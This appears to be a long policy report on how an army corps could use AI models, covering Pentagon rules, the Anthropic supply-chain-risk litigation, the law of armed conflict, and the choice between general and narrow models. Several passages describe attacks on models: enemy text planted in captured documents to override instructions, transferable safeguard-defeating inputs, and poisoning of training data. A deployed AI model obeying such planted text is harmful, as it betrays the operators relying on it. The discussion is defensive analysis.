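The Pentagon's rules on AI-written code nearly amount to an envelope for one of the eight tasks, writing small programs. They took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers may not enter non-public code or documents into an AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and has approval. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, review it as rigorously as code written by hand, and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve AI-generated changes to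 functions that are critical to security or safety. Because these rules cover only how people write programs, the corps would still need to specify what its programs may be used for. A program that adds up fuel records needs looser limits than one that sorts targets.

### Enforcing the limits

The easiest way to enforce an envelope of permitted tasks is to put it in the model's instructions, for example "Do not suggest targets". But the model processes an instruction as text, along with the operator's request and the documents, so the instruction makes forbidden answers less likely but not impossible. A long conversation, an unusual wording or a sentence that an enemy planted in a captured document can override it. If the instruction fails on one in every 1,000 requests it should block, a headquarters that makes 2,000 such requests a day should expect about two failures daily.

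Tool permissions are harder to get around because software outside the model enforces them. When the model requests a record from the target database, that software checks whether the model's account has access and refuses if it doesn't, however the request is worded. Permissions can fail too, usually because an administrator granted too much access or the software has a flaw, but an inspector can read through them, unlike a model's parameters. The corps can give its translation assistant access to a single folder and no way to send anything. It can let the forecasting agent read stock levels and save a draft, but allow only a logistics officer's account to dispatch a convoy.

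Permissions restrict what the model can read and do, but not what it can write. An assistant with access to intelligence reports has the material for a target list, and no database setting prevents an analyst from asking for one. The staff therefore still needs instructions and training on what analysts may ask for, and someone needs to read a log of their requests.

The gap matters because use can spread from an approved task to an unapproved one without anyone deciding that it should. An analyst asks the model to summarise reports on enemy artillery, as the envelope allows. A week later the analyst asks for the gun positions in a table, and then for the same table sorted by importance. A colleague pastes the top ten rows into a slide for the targeting meeting. The headquarters is now using a language model to rank targets, with the same software, account and permissions as before. Each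 request differed only slightly from the last, and the answers were probably useful, so nobody had an obvious reason to object.

Rules about where output may go are more likely to catch this than rules about what operators may type. The envelope can require a label on everything the model writes and bar labeled text from the targeting meeting unless it comes from the approved ranking tool, so the officer who runs the meeting knows what to look for. A request to widen the envelope should go to the person who would approve the new task, since the section head who approved summaries has no authority over targets. Similarly, the Department of Defense requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that has passed its senior review if the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

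### Who may set limits

A corps commander can choose only among uses that law, policy and contracts already allow. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers fought over whether a company may forbid some lawful uses of its model. The Pentagon wanted what are usually called "any lawful use" terms, under which the law and the government's own policies limit what the armed forces do with the model and the vendor adds no further limits.

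The best argument for such terms is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question its officials, and courts can review what they do, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If a vendor can forbid a lawful operation, it takes over a decision about the use of force that belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic*, 2026).

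*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank aligned with Trump, adds a practical argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. An officer would need to know both whether an operation was lawful and whether the vendor's employees would consider it permitted. On a platform with models from several companies, what is permitted could differ from one model to the next.

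Supporters of vendor restrictions can reply that the maker knows the model's faults, because its engineers have trained the model, watched it fail and run tests that the customer has not. A particular model may be too unreliable for a lawful use. If the maker believes that its model can't safely choose targets without a person, it has good reason not to sell the model for that purpose, even if the customer could legally use it that way.

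They can also argue that the state's own checks are weak. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, and that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the Iran war. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies its review of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The law may also lag behind the technology. Surveillance that was impractical because nobody could read all the results may become practical with a language model before legislators have considered it.

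These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The maker's knowledge of the model gives it strong grounds to disclose faults or refuse a sale, but weaker grounds to veto operations it can't see. The democratic argument is strong against a vendor that could change its rules during a war, but much weaker against one that states its exclusions before anyone signs a contract, because the government can then buy from someone else. The corps mainly needs to know the limits in advance and be sure that nobody outside can change them overnight. Any vendor warning that the model is unreliable at a task belongs in the envelope, whether or not the contract makes it binding.

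### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A dispute with Anthropic began when the department sought to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two possible uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Those exclusions did not rule out Claude's reported work on Maven, where people approved the strikes.

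After negotiations broke down, Hegseth publicly directed his department on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran began, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation is meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration, and no US company had publicly received it under these laws before. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. He and President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

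The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic called this a contradiction, since the Pentagon still relied on a model that other contractors could no longer use.

In court, Anthropic argued that the government had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for its views on AI safety. It also said the government had given it no chance to contest the designation. The Justice Department replied that the government acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its opinions. The department argued that the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and could disable military systems during operations.

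News reports disagree about who won because there are two cases. Hegseth invoked two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as the legal website Lawfare explains. Anthropic filed its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in that case. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, heard the other.

| | California case | Washington case |
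|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court declined to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Ruling still in effect in late September | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

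Lin called the government's record "slim". She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. They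 had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The judges disagreed about whether a company's openly declared restrictions can fall into the same category as hidden interference.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the federal government as a whole. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

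Seventeen former national security officials support the request. They point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding, which they see as a sign that officials came up with the reasons afterwards. They also fear that developers will abandon safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

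Neither court ruled on whether vendor restrictions are wise. The judges decided what the government may do to a supplier that insists on them.

### The June memorandum and the remaining suppliers

While both cases were pending, Trump changed the policy for future contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. These agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to one year.

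The memorandum's clause concerns a company's power over a system in service, and the words "any lawful use" do not appear in the document. A contract could arguably list forbidden uses and still satisfy the clause, as long as the company could not enforce the list by shutting something down.

Restrictions that come from training are harder to classify. If a model declines a task because its maker trained it to, the maker has arguably prevented a use. But an agency that knew about the refusals when it bought the model has arguably approved them. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract requirements. How these restrictions are classified will then depend largely on how officials word those requirements.

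*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does require agencies to respect civil liberties and makes commanders accountable for doing so. But like most presidential memoranda, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so compliance depends largely on the agencies themselves.

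OpenAI and Google are among the companies whose models have replaced Claude on Maven, so both have evidently reached terms that the Pentagon accepts. This alone does not show what either company gave up, because a contract can permit all lawful uses and still contain exclusions. How much those exclusions restrict the Pentagon depends on their wording. Suppose one contract forbids the model from directing weapons without a person's approval, and another forbids this only where law or Pentagon policy requires approval. The Pentagon could loosen the second limit by rewriting its policy, but it would have to change the contract to loosen the first.

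### What the law and Directive 3000.09 require

"Any lawful use" terms leave much of the protection to the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which binds states and their forces whatever software they use. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, and attack only the military targets. The duty of precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

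A model can help people meet these duties, for example by searching for a school beside a barracks, but it can't take over the duties. The Pentagon told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. A commander therefore can't defend a disproportionate attack by citing a model's score.

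Shoker and Dorsey argue that a tool can also raise the standard for judging an attack by making an additional precaution feasible. If the corps's software can check every proposed target against a current list of schools in a few seconds, the staff will find it harder to justify skipping that check.

US policy on weapon systems, set out in Directive 3000.09, also requires designs that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. This requirement is looser than many descriptions of it suggest. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon. The Pentagon nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

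Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that testing is realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as supervised weapons that intercept incoming missiles around a base. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed legislation on notification of these waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

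This describes the January 2023 version. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, but anyone relying on the details should check. It is also unclear how far the definitions will change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a complete rewrite.

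### When a person approves every target

The corps's target-ranking tool would probably not need the senior review, because the directive covers only weapon systems and the tool runs in a headquarters and fires nothing. If officials counted it as part of a weapon, they would probably class that weapon as semi-autonomous. That definition allows software to point out potential targets and prioritize selected ones, provided an operator decides which to engage.

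The same gap exists in the limits that AI companies set. Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue that red lines against fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the decision-support systems already in use. These systems find, rank and help validate targets while a person formally decides. A company can earn a reputation for restraint while its model is used in a process that gives people too little time to verify anything. The person's approval keeps the system within the company's limits, even if that person does none of the checking that precaution requires.

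This argument does not depend on proof that AI has increased civilian deaths. Such proof would be hard to obtain. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That count does not separate deaths in strikes that AI influenced from other deaths, or show how many people would have died without AI.

Evidence that AI protects civilians is also thin. The Pentagon reported that, in an Army exercise, new tools cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97%. The tools included an addition to Maven that maps the civilian environment. Shoker and Dorsey say that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy.

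A defender of the red lines could answer that a narrow limit is better than none. A ban on fully autonomous strikes rules out the case where nobody can catch an error, and it is easier to write into a contract than a rule about how carefully analysts must look. A vendor outside a classified network cannot time the analysts' checks, but the corps can, which is a good reason to put the minimum checking time in the corps's own envelope instead of relying on the vendor's terms.

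The updated directive could cover decision support explicitly. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendations and autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of software, from combining sensor data to deciding when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

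That would bring the corps's ranking tool under the weapons rules, but officials would struggle to decide where the chain begins. The tool may draw on summaries and translations from the same model. Including those could mean that a small change to the summarising assistant requires a weapons review, but excluding them would leave out summaries whose omissions could affect which targets an analyst sees. Sorting tasks by the harm their errors could do avoids some of this problem, because the staff can apply strict limits to summaries that reach the targeting meeting and looser ones to those that only help analysts choose what to read.

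Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. To meet that demand, the corps staff would need evidence that its five analysts, working with the actual software at the pace of a real operation, still notice when a proposed target is a school. A high score for the model would not be enough.

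## Choosing between a general, an adapted and a purpose-built model

The corps staff sorted its eight tasks one by one, so it can choose a different kind of system for each. It has four options: a commercial frontier model as sold, a general model adapted with military data, a purpose-built narrow system, or a general model that calls narrow tools. The choice affects how well the system does the work and how much the staff can learn about the system before using it.

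### How the four options work

A commercial model needs the least preparation because the vendor has already trained it. The staff sends it text and files and receives answers. The largest models run only in data centres, so the corps needs a working connection to use them. OpenAI's contract for classified networks requires its models to run only in the cloud. A company official explained in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that this limit keeps anyone from building the models directly into weapons, which need computing on the spot.

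The staff can adapt a general model by retrieval or by further training. In retrieval, search software finds relevant passages in the corps's own documents and adds them to the operator's question, and the model answers from that text. VictorBot, a US Army prototype, draws on soldiers' posts about lessons from the field and cites the threads it used. This is retrieval, although IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* describes the bot as trained on combat data. If a manual changes, the staff only has to replace the file. The search software can also leave out documents that an operator isn't allowed to read.

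Further training changes the model's parameters. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* reports that an engineer on the Army's CamoGPT chatbot expects an Army-specific model to recognise acronyms better and base its recommendations on doctrine. But adding a new manual then requires another training run, and nobody can reliably show a fact stored in the parameters to one operator and hide it from another. The Pentagon has planned to train commercial models on classified material such as surveillance reports. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports that experts warned such a model could reveal soldiers' names to employees who don't have permission to see them.

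A purpose-built narrow system often runs on modest hardware. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drone operators who reportedly hand control to a vision model before the drone comes within range of Russian jamming. The model then keeps the drone locked onto the target's image. Some narrow tools need no AI. In the Second World War, British controllers plotted fighter courses with a simple rule called the Tizzy angle, which raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude.

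A general model can also call such tools. If an officer asks how much fuel a brigade needs, the model can get the figure from a forecasting program, but it may still enter the wrong brigade or misreport the answer. In the invented test of supply forecasts, the narrow system was right 90% of the time. Suppose the model sends the right inputs 98% of the time and reports the result correctly 99% of the time, and any error makes the forecast wrong. The combination is then right about 87% of the time (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99), which is slightly worse than the narrow system alone but better than either general model, at 80%.

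| Option | Accuracy | Speed and hardware | Security | Upkeep | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model as sold | Good on many tasks, weaker on internal facts | Data centre and connection | Staff can't inspect the training data | Vendor's job, but updates may change behaviour | Separate tests for each task, with endless possible inputs |
| Adapted general model | Better on military terms and documents | Small versions run on a laptop | Data can stay on site, but the original model's faults remain | New documents or training runs | As above, plus the search or the side effects of training |
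| Purpose-built system | Often best on its task, useless elsewhere | Fast, often on small devices | Fewer kinds of input for an enemy to exploit | Its own data and engineers | Simplest, with one task and one standard |
| General model with narrow tools | Close to that of the tool | Needs both | More connections to protect | Both | The tool, the request and the report |

### The case against commercial models

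Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models. Their main reason is that builders of military systems must be able to document where every part came from, to show that nobody has tampered with it. Nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web and on the ratings of many paid workers. An enemy could plant text on websites that developers are likely to collect, or a worker could deliberately reward bad answers.

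Commercial models also give an enemy more ways to attack. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can find inputs that defeat one model's safeguards and also work on other models. An enemy could buy access to a public model, practise on it, and plant the text that worked in a document for the corps to capture. Further training would not reliably prevent this.

Their other concern is that rival forces could benefit from commercial models. These models learn from personal data, which an enemy could extract to identify and watch people. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. This supports the broader worry about rivals, but not the specific one about personal data. Separate military models would not prevent either problem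 while the commercial ones remained on sale.

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still make mistakes and could leak data through their answers. Their traceability argument also counts against most adapted models, because a commercial model tuned on Army manuals is still shaped by whatever was in its original training data. Only a model trained from scratch on documented sources would avoid this problem, and they leave open whether anyone can build a useful one.

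*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that armed forces should hold foundation models to the same standards as other defence systems. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have no such agreed limit and have loosened the meaning of terms like "safety" and "red-teaming", which they call "safety revisionism". They also argue that the companies justify lower safety thresholds by pointing to a race with China.

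They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That difference is a good reason not to approve a model merely because it makes as few errors as an analyst. But the corps can't leave its intelligence reports unread, so it still needs to know whether the model does better or worse than the tired analysts who would otherwise read them.

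Khlaaf has also warned that vendors can change a model's behaviour after the sale. The AI Now Institute recounts that Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before a user's text. The June memorandum requires government approval for material changes, but officials would need their own tests to detect unreported ones.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, makes a narrower criticism in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He argues that general models may be suitable for coordinating work, but that the work itself should go to expert agents or, better, to tested functions that do only what someone asks of them. He also says officials should measure accuracy under mission conditions and approve a model for specific uses, rather than declare it safe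 for government in general. His argument allows for commercial models, preferably combined with narrow tools.

Start-ups that sell military models agree that general ones are a poor fit, and they have a commercial interest in saying so. Andrew Markoff, a co-founder of Smack Technologies, told Defense One that models like Claude can't work out which weapons and sensors must be where, and when, in a large strike. That is a real weakness, but a general model could call a scheduling program to do the calculation. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, accepts that no start-up will beat the largest models on reasoning tests. He argues that a model 85% as capable is still better if it works on a poor connection and the stronger one runs in a data centre that troops can't reach.

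The Army is building a "model armory" to get AI tools to soldiers near the front, and a senior official also expects low bandwidth and cut links to be a problem in a large war, according to Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026).

### What a general model offers in return

The best argument for commercial models is their breadth. In February and March 2026, examiners at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers studying there take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four models passed without the course materials. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

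The eight examiners knew that they were grading AI, and an examination differs from staff work. The models also made mistakes that would matter in a headquarters. ChatGPT described an outdated acquisition process as current, and Gemini gave the wrong name for the concept that guides how the US services fight together. Retrieval from current documents could prevent many such errors without new training.

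A general model also needs to be installed and secured only once for many tasks. In an invented example, a narrow system takes 100 staff-days to set up and test, while a general model takes 200 days to install and secure, plus 20 days of testing per task. For *n* tasks, the narrow systems take 100*n* days and the general model takes 200 + 20*n*. The general model takes less time from the third task on, and for all eight it takes 360 days instead of 800. Dangerous tasks reduce the saving, because 20 days of testing would not be enough for a system that ranks targets.

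A general model is also useful for work that nobody planned for. If a dam bursts and local officials send hundreds of damage reports in an unfamiliar format, the staff can give them to a general model that afternoon, while engineers would probably need weeks to build a narrow tool. The commander would have to approve the new use on little evidence, so people would need to check the output closely.

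General models also improve quickly, and one new version can help with all eight tasks. But it can perform worse than the old version on one of them, so the staff has to repeat its tests.

### Small military models against GPT-5

If a small model tuned on military data could match a frontier model, the corps could avoid the data centre and lose little accuracy. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that sells such small models, claims to have built one that does. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The company then trained it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that other language models had written from military documents.

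They compared the resulting model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, running both at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A separate model graded the answers.

| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
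| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

A "tie" means only that the difference could easily be due to chance. On the medic questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5, which still counted as a tie. At the high setting, it made about 69% more. The company keeps the absolute scores secret, so readers can't tell how serious these gaps are. At the medium setting, if GPT-5 got 25 of the 446 questions wrong, EdgeRunner's model would have got 33 wrong, but if GPT-5 got 100 wrong, EdgeRunner's model would have got 132 wrong.

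Three of the four test sets also came from the process that produced the training data, though with different prompts, and Army officers then checked them. The company removed questions whose wording overlapped with the training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found with other tests that such filtering misses reworded duplicates. A former Army expert wrote the cyber questions without AI, which makes them the fairest set, but 142 questions were too few to show which of the two models was better.

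*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gap. The South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96% of the funding and employs some of the researchers. The team started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages: first on 107 million tokens of US military and government documents, then on 255,000 military questions with answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They mixed in general material to preserve the model's other abilities.

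| Model | Written answers, score out of 100 | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base model | 56.0 | 72.0% |
| After military documents | 60.7 | 78.5% |
| After questions and answers | 63.5 | 85.1% |
| After better and worse answers | 64.5 | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, no military training | 62.8 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5, no military training | 72.3 | 92.2% |

After training on military data, the small model outscored a model with almost four times as many parameters, but it did not outscore GPT-5. The test may favour both the tuned model and GPT-5. The same process generated the test and the tuned model's training questions, although the test used documents held back from training. GPT-5 then filtered the questions for quality.

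Both comparisons mostly measure knowledge of military texts, and GPT-5 apparently had to answer from memory. The corps would let a frontier model search the manuals, which could remove much of the small model's advantage. GPT-5 was also released in August 2025, and both frontier and open models have improved since.

EdgeRunner and the Army announced a newer model in August 2026, trained partly on data from CamoGPT. The company claims it cuts errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests, but the announcement in Intelligence Community News, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, does not name the model that the new model was compared with. Military training seems to help small models, and the corps should not use an untuned small model in place of a tuned one, because in *WARBENCH* (2026) a very small general model scored 31% for compliance with the law of war, against 92% for the best frontier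 model.

Small models have a stronger case on cost and speed. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that, at 2025 prices, a user who puts 25 questions to GPT-5 every workday would cost $249 a year. Twenty-five agent tasks a day would cost $6,273 a year, and a monitoring program that runs every minute would cost $14,454. A local model has no charge per use, but the estimate leaves out hardware, electricity and support staff. To write a typical answer of 2,625 tokens, gpt-oss-20b would take about 10 seconds with a powerful graphics card and almost two minutes on a light laptop, while GPT-5 would take 17 seconds.

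### Depending on one vendor

The Pentagon learned how hard it is to replace a model when it ordered Claude off its networks in early 2026. Claude had been the first frontier model on classified networks, and for a time the department had no alternative there. Emil Michael said the department's leaders realised they had no alternative after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude.

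Switching models involved much more work than selecting a replacement. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people familiar with the matter who said Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and an IT contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

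The move went faster than that estimate. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by 11 September, officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October. Stan reported that Sankar claimed in October that the completed switch had no operational impact. His claim needs some caution because his company did much of the replacing, and the accounts from March suggest that at least some offices lost time.

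Adding a vendor is slow even for unclassified work. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The corps could lose a model because the vendor withdraws it or, as in this case, because the government bans the vendor, and it controls neither decision. It can prepare by testing a second model on the same tasks and keeping its prompts and test questions in its own files. ExecutiveGov reports that several vendors were operating on the Pentagon's classified networks by July, so a second model is now a realistic option. A second model does not protect against an attack that works on both.

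An open model gives the corps a copy that no vendor can switch off or alter, but someone still has to maintain it. CamoGPT has a team of about eight, and a headquarters that uses an open model may depend on a team that small, or on a young start-up, instead of on the original vendor.

### Choices for three of the corps's tasks

The staff should use a commercial model with retrieval for questions about regulations. Regulations change too often for further training to keep up, and a link to the rule lets the operator check an answer in a minute or two. Most of the material is unclassified, and several vendors could supply the model. A small local model with a copy of the same documents can serve as a backup when the connection fails.

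Supply forecasts should come from the narrow forecasting system, with a general model to collect the inputs and explain the result. Showing the system's figure directly on the screen prevents the general model from misreporting it and raises the expected accuracy from 87% to 88%. Officers should also be able to enter the inputs themselves. This gives them the system's full 90% accuracy if they make no mistakes, and lets them keep producing forecasts if the general model is unavailable.

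Target ranking needs a purpose-built system, which for now should be used only in exercises. Analysts can read its scoring rule, and testers can change one input at a time, such as the distance to a school, and see whether the ranking changes as it should. A general model's ranking might depend on the wording of a report, or on a sentence that an enemy planted in it.

The narrow system can also fail, because it would rank a school as a barracks if its database listed it as one, as military databases did in Minab. A general model could search recent reports for signs of civilians and attach a warning to a target, but it should not be able to move a target up the list. Analysts would still have to verify targets without a warning, since the model may have missed the signs.

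## Dividing the work between operator and model

The corps staff has chosen systems for three of its tasks, but it still has to decide which parts of the work its people will do. This is harder with a general-purpose model than with a narrow system because the operator's job changes from one request to the next.

### What the operator has to know

*Intro to HCI*, a textbook chapter on automation, describes interviews with pathologists who worked with a neural network. To use it effectively, they needed to know more about its strengths and limits. They also wanted to know what its designers had built it to do and what kind of data they had trained it on. Someone who works with one narrow system for months can learn all this.

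The operator of a general-purpose model has more to do, because the operator must set the goal, supply background that a colleague would already know, and judge summaries, programs and orders by different standards. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build an AI agent for a staff-college wargame, learned not to accept the first answer, and her team refined the output with increasingly precise requests, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. The manager of COA-GPT, an experimental Army planning system, considers communicating intent to machines across a scattered team a major scientific hurdle. His system therefore lets leaders draw on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

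The operator must also know which tasks the model does badly. Siegel reports in *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat* that Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, found AI very helpful for mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its mission requires. Bell found it no good for developing courses of action, partly because it couldn't understand three-dimensional space. Both tasks involve reading reports and writing about plans, so an officer without Bell's experience might expect the model to do them equally well. Bell was describing one brigade at one training centre, and newer models may do better.

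Operators gain this experience more slowly when they spread their work over many tasks. Suppose an operator checks 200 outputs in ten weeks, the model errs in 5% of them, and the operator notices every error. If all 200 are supply forecasts, the operator will see about ten errors, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. If the outputs are spread evenly over eight tasks, each task has only 25 outputs, with one or two errors on average. The chance of seeing no errors on a given task is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. After ten weeks, the operator would have seen no errors on about two of the eight tasks, and would see those tasks as safer than they are.

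The staff can fix much of this by recording errors in one shared log. With ten such operators, the log would cover 250 outputs and 12 or 13 errors for each task. According to DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, the Army's doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth train everyone in basic use of AI and plan to have one expert, a "master gunner", in each division of their office. The corps could give each staff section a similar expert to keep the log and tell colleagues which tasks need the closest checking.

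### Four functions in one conversation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A machine may do nearly all of one function and none of another. A radar, for example, acquires information automatically but can leave every choice to a person. The researchers wanted designers to decide separately for each function how much to automate, considering the effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, as well as the machine's reliability and the consequences of an error.

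With a general-purpose model, the operator can change that division just by typing. Suppose an operations officer uses one to plan a brigade's river crossing:

| Function | What the officer asks for | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | All reports on the river's bridges since Monday | The search misses a report |
| Analysing it | A list of bridges that can carry tanks | The list relies on old measurements |
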